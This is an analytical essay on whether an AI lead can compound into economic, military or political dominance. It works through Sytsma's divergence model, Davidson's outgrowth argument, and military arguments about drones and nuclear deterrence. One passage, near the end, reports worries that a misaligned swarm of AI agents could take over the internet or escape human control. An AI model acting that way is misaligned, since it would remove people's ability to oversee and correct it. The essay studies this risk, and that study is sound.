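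This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error, which produced most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The sevenfold increase is large partly because the earlier pace was so slow. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

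Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. If gw is right, the fast progress should end once OpenAI has used up this backlog, whereas loss should keep falling quickly through 2027 if AI is speeding up research.

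### What acceleration has done to the gaps so far

A company that speeds up has not necessarily pulled away from its rivals. METR studied only Anthropic, and Pachocki's curve covers only OpenAI. Kaplan has published a loss curve for Anthropic, which also falls over time, but we can't simply subtract one curve from the other because the companies divide text into pieces differently and train on different data, and both affect the loss.

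The Epoch index suggests that accelerations have so far helped followers at least as much as leaders. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist later looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when the company took the lead, and Anthropic caught up after a similar speedup in late 2025.

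So OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their speed once, and the frontier did not become four times as fast. nostalgebraist asks why we should credit AI coding agents with Anthropic's acceleration when they were too weak to explain OpenAI's. Perhaps Anthropic started training reasoning models on a large scale later. METR's evidence about the role of AI may answer this, but Anthropic has withheld much of it. Either way, OpenAI's head start did not grow by itself. Anthropic found the same source of speed about a year later, and for a while it moved faster than OpenAI.

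The gap between open-weight and closed models shows one hint of the fixed-lag effect. This year's gap has averaged four months, or 8 points on the Epoch index, which implies a pace of 24 points a year, well above the long-term rate of 14. Sudden jumps by the leaders could explain the mismatch, but so could a faster frontier with followers still four months behind. In that case, the same four months now represent a larger difference in capability than they did in 2025. There is no such sign yet between the two leading companies, since OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 within eight days.

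## When an economic lead feeds on itself

OpenAI took eight days to match Anthropic's best model in November 2026, but a data centre takes between fifteen months and five and a half years to build. A lead in models can therefore disappear while a lead in hardware, income and the everyday use of AI keeps growing. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Sytsma (2026), models a contest between two economies to find out when that would happen. It counts a self-widening lead as a decisive economic advantage only if the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes the leader's ability to dominate, whether or not it wants to.

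### How growth differences add up

Suppose two countries start with equal incomes, and the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's then grows by a fixed percentage each year.

| Leader's extra growth per year | Income ratio after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 |
| 5% | 2.65 |
| 10% | 6.7 |
| 26% | about 100 |

A small difference in growth rates can produce a large income gap if it lasts long enough. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The gap widened that much because Britain grew just 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Mali for more than two centuries.

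Sytsma's benchmark for an extreme outcome is a leader with 100 times the follower's income after 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire annual output. To reach that income ratio, the leader would have to grow 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower, which is slightly below the 30% annual growth that economists often use to define explosive growth. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, had estimated that economies where AI agents do at least 90% of research and development could grow 25 points faster by 2045 than economies that use AI only as a tool. That estimate is for the end of the period, so the average difference over the 20 years would presumably be lower.

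A large gap can also open without feeding on itself. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supposes that AI raises growth in the richest economies to 18% a year over 15 years and that poorer countries follow the same path ten years later. For two economies on the same path, we can calculate the gap from the lag:

income ratio = e^(lag in years × rise in the annual growth rate)

If growth starts at about 2%, it rises by 16 percentage points. Over a ten-year delay, that extra growth compounds to a factor of e^(10 × 0.16), or about 5. This matches Coefficient Giving's estimate that the delay would leave poorer countries with a fifth of the income they could have had. A country only seven months behind would end up 10% poorer.

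Coefficient Giving expects a long delay mainly because automation pays best where wages are high. In its example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves an employer $15,000 in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, Malawi, a worker costs $2,000, so the same robot would cost $48,000 more than the worker.

Once both economies are growing at 18%, the ratio stays at 5. If the boost to growth is temporary, the follower later closes the gap. The size of the gap has no effect on either country's growth in this calculation, whereas in Sytsma's model it does.

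### Four gaps and three equations

Sytsma imagines two economies that produce a single good with capital, human labour and AI that can do any human job. He measures four gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses. The hardware gap, h, covers chips, data centres and electricity. The capital gap, k, covers everything else people build to produce things, such as factories and roads.

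Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two sides are level, 0.1 means the leader is about 10% ahead, 0.69 means it has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The income gap, y, combines the others:

y = 0.3 × k + 0.7 × (x + z)

The 0.3 is the usual share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Sytsma runs the model in two versions. In one, investment responds at once, the capital gap equals x + z, and the income gap does too. In the other, investment catches up slowly:

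change in k per year = δ × (y − k)

Here δ is the rate at which capital wears out. In the slow version, if the leader becomes 50% more productive, its income is at first only 33% higher, and the gain approaches 50% as the leader builds the extra factories. The follower has some time to catch up while this happens.

Three equations determine how the other gaps change:

change in x per year = φ + λx × x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

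change in z per year = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h, if z is larger)

change in h per year = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | temporary outside push to the leader's technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
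| λh | effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | how much using AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | how much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | how strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | how much extra income speeds up hardware growth | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| δ | rate at which capital wears out | 0.07 to 0.12 |

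Another parameter, η, is the productivity of AI relative to a person and ranges from 1 to 16. An AI system that never stops works about four times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week, and Sytsma also allows it to be up to four times as efficient. η doesn't appear in the three equations because the deployment gap already includes it.

A negative λ means that a gap shrinks by itself as the follower copies, invests and hires. At −0.14, the gap halves in five years. A positive λx means that the technology gap widens by itself, as it might if better AI did better AI research. β and ρ connect technology with use. If the leader uses 10% more AI than the follower, a β of 0.1 adds about 1% a year to its technological lead, and a β of 0.9 adds about 9%.

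### When a lead fades and when it explodes

The simplest case is the one in which hardware is plentiful, investment responds at once, and the temporary pushes have ended. A lead then fades only if it passes both parts of a test:

λx + λz < 0

λx × λz > β × ρ

The first line requires the gaps, taken together, to shrink by themselves. The second requires the forces that shrink them to be stronger than the loop in which better technology leads to more use, which further improves the technology.

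If λx = λz = −0.2, their sum is −0.4, so the first condition holds, and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the lead fades. If the leader starts 5% ahead in both technology and deployment, its income is 10% higher at first and less than 4% higher after ten years.

With β and ρ both at 0.9, their product is 0.81, far above 0.04. The same 10% income lead becomes a 25-fold lead after five years and a hundredfold lead half a year later. Followers copy as fast as in the last example, but use and improvement now reinforce each other much faster. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. The loop doesn't require AI that improves itself, since λx is still negative.

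A shortage of hardware slows the flywheel considerably. The leader can't use AI that it has no chips to run, so the deployment that counts is limited to h, and hardware grows only as income pays for it. The condition for a widening lead is then:

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

The lead still widens if β stays at 0.9, λh is −0.2 as well, and the leader turns extra income into hardware at the highest rate Sytsma considers, a μ of 0.1. But a leader that starts 5% ahead in technology and hardware then needs about 23 years to become a hundred times richer. If μ is 0.003, which Sytsma bases on current spending, the lead fades.

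The turning point in this example is a μ of about 0.036. Sytsma scales μ so that 0.1 corresponds to extra spending of 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure, comparable to a wartime mobilisation. On that scale, the turning point would be extra spending of about 3.6% of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh's projected spending is the same share of American GDP, but that doesn't mean the lead will widen. μ measures how far a lead in income speeds up hardware growth, and two countries could both spend 3.6% without either gaining on the other. The example also uses a very high β.

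Scarce hardware can even stop a lead that would otherwise explode. In Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario, all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4. The scenario fails the simple test, because 0.08 is more than 0.0225. But hardware is scarce and μ is 0.05, so the gap eventually shrinks by about 2% a year, and the leader stays ahead for decades without pulling away.

### Four thousand simulated contests

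Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run. He varied the length of the head start and the speed of investment, which gave eight settings with 500 runs each.

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead widens, below 100-fold | Reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
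| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Whether a lead fades depends on the feedback parameters, which Sytsma drew from the same ranges each time, and hardly at all on the length of the head start. But a longer head start makes the initial gap larger, so more of the leads that widen reach the hundredfold mark within the 20 years.

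These head starts are different from the lags of a few months between AI models. A 24-month head start means the leader gets an outside boost to technology, deployment and hardware for 24 months. Even without feedback, an average draw of 0.5 would widen each gap by 1.0 in that time, giving the leader 2.7 times as much of all three. With fast investment, the leader would already be more than seven times as rich. A company or country whose models are two years ahead might have a much smaller economic advantage than that.

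Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96%, had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through the loop between income and hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone. Flywheels usually ran short of hardware as deployment grew, and the outcome then depended on investment. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's shorter article about the results, reports a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years when λx is positive and 14.5 years when it is not. The fastest runs took about three years.

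In the runs where the lead widened but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times its rival's after 20 years. A country could reach that ratio by growing 1.3% a year faster than its rival, which is quite ordinary. So most runs ended either with two comparable economies or with one far larger than the other.

There is so little in between because the gap in the equations is the logarithm of the ratio. When feedback makes the gap grow at a steady percentage rate, the ratio squares each time the gap doubles. Starting from 1.3, successive doublings give 1.7, 2.9, 8.2 and 67. A ratio of 1.3 alone isn't enough to tell whether the lead is fading or is four doublings away from overwhelming the follower.

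### What the percentages measure

The table's percentages for one economy becoming a hundred times richer than its rival (39–62%) depend on how often Sytsma's random draws produced strong feedback. He chose the ranges for those draws to cover many possibilities, so the percentages are not estimates of how likely that outcome is. His article describes the results as "structural dynamics rather than calibrated forecasts".

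He drew λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5% of the runs. Those runs started with a technology gap that widens by itself, and such leads can never fade in the model, whatever the other parameters are. Of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λx, 78% reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% of the other 1,500 or so.

If Sytsma had drawn λx from −0.30 to 0.10, only a quarter of the runs would have had a positive value. At most about 24% of all runs would then have reached a hundredfold gap, assuming those with a positive value got there no more often than before, and weaker feedback would probably have lowered that share. With no positive values, it would have been about 5%. The article's claim that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions" is therefore hard to accept for the extreme cases, since nearly all of them needed a positive λx.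 Sytsma himself writes that the upper end of the range he used has no historical precedent.

His derivation of that upper end also has a problem, because it uses an estimate of a steady growth advantage to set how strongly the advantage compounds. He starts from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation could speed up AI software, assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, and arrives at about 0.53 a year, which he rounds down to 0.5. This is how much faster the leader's technology would grow than the follower's. In the equation, though, λx is multiplied by the gap. A λx of 0.5 adds 0.5 a year only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. It adds less when the gap is smaller and more when it is larger.

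The ranges for β and ρ also make widening leads more likely. Sytsma had no data for either, so he let both vary between 0 and 1. Their product averages 0.25, while the product of λx and λz can't exceed 0.108 when both are negative. If hardware were always plentiful, only about one in seven of the draws with a negative λx would produce a fading lead. Hardware shortages largely explain why 20% of all runs converged.

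The simulations show only that a lead can widen by itself even while knowledge leaks to rivals, and which quantities researchers would have to measure to find out whether a real lead is widening this way. Nobody has yet measured β or ρ for AI at the level of a national economy. Most firms still use AI lightly, so there has been little to measure.

### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could escape. He took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower, and changed the parameters from there. One package of changes, which he calls full-stack denial, represents restrictions on chips, supply chains and construction that slow the leader's research and hardware growth. In the medium version, β and μ fall by a fifth, the hardware bottleneck tightens by two fifths, λx falls by 0.04 and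 λh by 0.02. The other package, ecosystem containment, represents technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access that make it harder for the leader to sell its AI in other countries.

| Policy | Avoided 100-fold, positive λx | Average delay otherwise | Avoided 100-fold, negative λx | Average delay otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
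| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

Denial works well against leads that depend on investment, because it weakens several links in the loop at once. It does badly when λx is positive, partly because the policies are small. Subtracting 0.04 from a λx of 0.3 leaves 0.26, so the gap keeps widening. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would do much better in the model, although Sytsma may well be right that no such policy exists. The figures for a negative λx also come from only about 80 runs.

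He defines a decisive economic advantage as one that the follower's feasible policies can't undo, but in his results strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the investment-driven cases. Either denial on that scale isn't feasible for a country five times poorer than its rival, or those leads weren't decisive by his definition.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. When λx is positive, strong denial that began early succeeded in about a quarter of cases, about twice as often as strong denial that began at the fivefold mark. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker when investment drives the lead. In those cases, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, and tripling its strength at the fivefold mark raised its success rate from 30% to 93%.

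The reason early action helps is also rather artificial. In these equations, whether a policy shrinks the gap doesn't depend on how large the gap already is, except when hardware becomes scarce or plentiful. A policy that only slows the gap's growth does better if it starts early because the simulation ends after 20 years. The follower's measures also cost it nothing and work equally well however poor it has become. A real government might lose the money and allies it needs for such measures as it falls behind, which would be a better reason to act early.

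In practice, it is the leader, the United States, that restricts chip sales. In Sytsma's model, this widens the hardware gap.

### Limits on a widening gap

Several of Sytsma's assumptions make it easier for a gap to grow without limit. One is that AI can replace people perfectly, so a shortage of people never limits growth. In an economy with 100 workers and AI that does the work of another 100, doubling the AI raises total labor from 200 to 300. When AI does the work of 10,000, doubling it almost doubles the total.

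In an appendix, Sytsma considers what happens if people remain useful for some tasks. He calculates how much 1% more AI adds to effective labour:

gain in % = a^ε / (1 + a^ε)

Here a is the amount of AI labour relative to human labour, and ε is 1 if the two are perfect substitutes. When AI does 16 times as much work as people, the gain is 0.94% for perfect substitutes and 0.8% if ε is 0.5. Sytsma concludes that human bottlenecks fade as AI does more of the work. But if the two are complements, ε is negative and the bottlenecks get worse. At −1, the value behind the strict formula for research labour and computing power, the gain is only 0.06%, and it keeps falling as AI labour grows. A widening deployment gap would then add almost nothing to the income gap, but a widening technology gap still could add to it, because better technology in this model also makes human workers more productive.

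Another assumption is that the parameters never change. In the example with β and ρ at 0.9, the leader is a hundred times as rich after five and a half years, 10,000 times as rich a year later, and 100 million times as rich a year after that. The parameters would have to change long before the gap grew that large.

The follower's ability to catch up might grow with the gap, since a country that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that this would turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. A simple version is:

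change in gap per year = a × gap − c × gap²

Here a is the rate at which a small gap widens, and c is how much catching up intensifies as the gap grows. The gap stops growing when it reaches a / c. If a is 0.1 and c is 0.02, the gap stops at 5, which is an income ratio of about 148. If c is 0.1 instead, it stops at 1, a ratio of about 2.7. So a lead that feeds on itself at first could still end up as an ordinary one.

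History suggests that followers can catch up quickly, but full automation might make that harder. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, points out that poor countries have been able to grow fast because they have many workers who become much more productive with imported machines and know-how. If machines can do all the work, that advantage disappears, and countries' incomes per person stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. Sytsma's negative λs are based on evidence, such as patents and the spread of smartphones, from a time when production still needed people. If Trammell is right, those values overstate how much followers would catch up, and the gap would last, though it wouldn't necessarily widen.

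The follower could also have advantages. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) describes a simulation in which the United States keeps a steady lead in output over China as long as AI assists people. When AI produces things independently, growth depends more on how many AI agents a country has and how capable they are. China may then narrow the gap by expanding both, and under some conditions it overtakes the United States. Sytsma argues that China's experience with building infrastructure quickly could also help it gain an advantage without the best models.

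### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the essay speculative.

When all countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes don't change. Davidson argues that AI and robots able to do all mental and physical work would change this, because a country could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output and then more labour. Growth would get faster and faster. He admits that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. His illustration uses this formula:

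output after t years = Y / (1 − k × Y × t)

Suppose a country's growth rate is k times its current output, where k is a constant that is the same for every country. Larger economies then grow faster. If the world consists of two countries with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.0005, they start by growing at 3% and 2% a year.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
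| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger country starts 1.5 times as big and ends up about 50 times as big, even though it has no technological lead. This is a very pure example of a compounding prize rule.

But countries that trade don't grow separately. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. He thinks AI could get the United States there, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25% share can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, the American share would reach 73%, close to the 70% he suggests. The United States and its allies together already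 produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML and other foreign suppliers know about making chips. Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output could cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get a trade deal that preserved its lead. Even if a sudden break cut output everywhere by two thirds, the leader would keep its share. An economy that doubles every year or faster can make up such a loss quickly.

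Davidson also considers whether outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51. He thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could prevent its regions from breaking away.

### Copying and selling abroad

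The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy whatever the leader sells. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, which would greatly reduce their revenue. He thinks this would take an unusually united effort, perhaps with the United States and its allies extending today's chip controls against authoritarian countries.

Companies would also have strong reasons to build things abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States and AI is more valuable when it can direct them. Workers in a German factory might follow instructions from an American AI system to build better robots. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany, and the German government could tax the output. If several American companies competed to supply the AI, the Germans might keep most of the profit. The United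 States could lead in AI while much of the growth took place elsewhere.

Kokotajlo challenged this on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He repeated his view that copying would not speed up as much as research, and added that the leader's products would be obsolete by the time anyone had copied them. Davidson asked why AI would speed up copying less, when copying is easier. It turned out that Davidson had assumed both sides had similarly capable AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader had AI that capable.

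Davidson and Kokotajlo came closest to agreement on factories. Davidson accepted that a country could outgrow the rest of the world if it acquired more than half of the world's useful physical capital within six months of the end of a burst of software progress. Suppose the country starts with a quarter, similar to America's share of world output, and other countries' capital stays constant. It would then have to triple its own capital to reach half. That would take less than five months if its capital doubled every three months, but 19 months if it doubled once a year, and by then a follower six months behind would have caught up in AI. Kokotajlo considers the faster pace plausible, but Davidson is less sure.

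Existing companies could also slow the leader down. Davidson gives the example of ASML, which could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months, and work with the next one. Kokotajlo answers that a superintelligent AI could buy ASML, hire away its staff, win over its suppliers or hack its computers. He assumes a leader so capable that hardly any bottleneck would delay it for six months.

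Even a successful leader would lose its advantage if technology reached its limits and followers caught up. Davidson responds that the leader could first claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system would keep that share after its technological lead had gone. But to increase its share, a country with 60% of output would have to claim far more than 60% of the resources, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

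He also thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, its factories and robots would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that they would double about once a year soon after AGI, though he later added that a burst of software progress beforehand could speed up the doubling. At one doubling a year, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

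## From an AI lead to military and political power

In Davidson's scenario, one country comes to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. This takes years unless its factories multiply very fast. Force could be quicker, because a country with far better weapons would not need more than half of world output if it could disarm everyone else.

### A threshold for domination

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. Under this definition, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, an actor can have the advantage without using it.

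A country just below the threshold might win most of its wars but would still have to bargain with its strongest rivals, while a country just above it could choose not to. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how large an AI lead would be enough, which must depend on the rival's defences and on how fast the leader can build things. He thought one project was more likely to get far ahead of all the others if AI went from human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks rather than years.

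Many arguments about AI and war concern outcomes short of world domination, such as winning one war or intimidating one rival. Evidence that a small lead could be enough for these is not yet evidence that it could be enough for the world domination Bostrom described.

### The case that a modest lead could be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over countries without it. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours.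 Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and the coalition lost 31.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20 to 30 years of military technology that separated the two sides in the Gulf War, but a seven-month lead would equal only about six years of normal progress. He thinks even a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because the leader might have AI that could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking while the follower's AI was only about as capable as people.

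The Gulf War supports him less than the tank losses suggest. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's technology was so effective partly because Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly and failing to post lookouts. The coalition also stopped well short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another 12 years despite his army's defeat.

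Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, makes a more limited claim and describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and by 2028 American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the loopholes stay open and China is only a few months behind. Anthropic says that calling the competition a race gives "the false impression that there is a finish line", and it doesn't claim that a two-year lead would bring world domination. It expects the lead to deter aggression, attract allies and give Washington leverage over Beijing. It also expects the lead to widen, since better AI would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials.

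*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mainly argues that companies should improve their models more slowly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he wants the slowdown among American companies to be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slowed more than that, he writes, Chinese projects would pull ahead and be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

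So Amodei sees a lead partly as time that the leader can use for safety. The American lead is probably too short for what he wants to do. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra puts it at six to nine months, and says it would be closer to 18 months if Chinese companies didn't distil American models. Only the longer lead would allow a delay of more than a year. This may be why Amodei combines his call for slower progress with measures against China, which he believes would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes that forecast along with a Chinese technology commentator, Xiang Ligang, who calls Amodei's rhetoric hostile and groundless. Anthropic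 would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, but that doesn't settle whether its military argument is right.

### A capability that the rival lacks

To turn an AI lead into domination, a country would need a capability that its rival lacks. It would also have to design weapons or plan operations around that capability, produce the weapons in sufficient numbers, avoid nuclear retaliation, and be willing to act before the rival caught up. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all five would be 17%. At 90% each, it would be 59%.

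The result is so sensitive because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, so small doubts about each step compound. People who expect domination can reply that success at one step makes success at the others more likely, since an AI good enough to invent a new weapon might also be good enough to design the factory and find the enemy's submarines. In that case, most of the uncertainty is in the first step.

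Bauschard thinks Amodei hasn't shown that a Chinese lead would get even that far. Different countries can lead in hacking, robotics, energy and the adoption of AI. He argues that a lead matters only when it lets one country do something to its rival that it otherwise couldn't. His example of a serious lead is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect, counter or recover from. He doesn't deny that this could happen, but a higher place on a general ranking wouldn't show that China could do it.

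Anthropic's example is its own model Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Defenders can also use the model to repair flaws quickly. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A hacking ability like this is most valuable to an attacker before the other side has a similar tool to find and repair the same flaws.

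Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be enough for one country to dominate another. They imagine capability divided into numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but there may be no level at which a country dominates another just one level below. A modest lead would then bring domination only if progress became so fast that a lead of a few months amounted to many levels.

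They add that a rival could catch up by stealing the leader's technology. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Aschenbrenner likewise expected China to steal the key algorithms or the finished model unless American companies improved their security very soon. His argument for a decisive lead therefore depends on secrecy that he believed the leader didn't have.

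People who doubt that leads will stay small usually point to a fast intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such an explosion would also raise the risk of people losing control of AI, in which case no government would have the advantage. Bauschard notes a similar tension in Amodei's essay, where Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet, yet assumes that the same kind of system would obey the Chinese government. These positions are consistent, because Amodei considers the two possibilities separately and thinks either would be dangerous. But he has to subtract whatever probability he gives to loss of control from the probability of Chinese domination.

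### From a capability to an armed force

Anthropic says that a government could deploy new software for targeting, hacking or coordinating drone swarms in "weeks, not years". It also says that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

Hardware takes longer. Bauschard points out that a country with a high-scoring model still has to obtain minerals, make parts, build factories, train units and move the equipment to the war before it can use drones. Even when the weapons already exist, deploying them can take months. After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the coalition spent five and a half months assembling its forces, and the fighting took another six weeks. The whole operation lasted almost seven months, about the same as China's average lag in AI between 2023 and 2025.

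We can compare better weapons with more weapons using a formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. It applies to battles in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit:

fighting strength = quality of each unit × number of units²

Suppose better AI makes each of the leader's drones twice as effective. If a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, the follower can match this with 41% more drones, because 1.41 squared is about 2. China has an advantage in numbers, since it already makes most of the world's small commercial drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the similar view of Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

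Lanchester's formula also shows how a small lead can have a large effect in a single battle. If both sides have 100 drones and the leader's are 5% more effective, a fight to the finish leaves the leader with 22 drones and the follower with none. That battle is close to winner-take-all, but the war may not be, because the follower can retreat, build more drones, or fight somewhere that suits it better. Real battles also involve more luck than the formula allows for.

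Aschenbrenner argues that robots would solve the problem of numbers by building the weapons. He expects that once AI could run robot factories, the leader would produce billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. This would probably take longer than the current lead would last, and the leader would need enough factories to start with. An attack by hacking alone would need no factories, which is why the shortest routes to domination in his chapter begin with hacking.

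Even in software, the best model may not give a country the best armed forces. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argues in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster, has better operational data, and connects them to its command systems. Either the leader or a follower could be ahead in all three, and Estes's argument gives no reason to think that a better model is worthless to an army that uses it well.

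### Nuclear retaliation

A country with nuclear weapons can avoid domination without winning a war if it persuades the attacker that some of its weapons would survive and reach their targets. Nuclear deterrence is therefore the strongest objection to the view that a modest AI lead could decide the outcome.

Suppose that a country has 600 warheads, roughly the size of China's arsenal in 2025. The attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one on the ground or at sea, and its missile defences stop 90% of those that survive:

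chance that a given warhead gets through = 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.999^600 = 45%

The attacker would face nearly even odds of losing at least one city. To reduce the risk to 1%, each warhead's chance of getting through could be no more than about one in 60,000.

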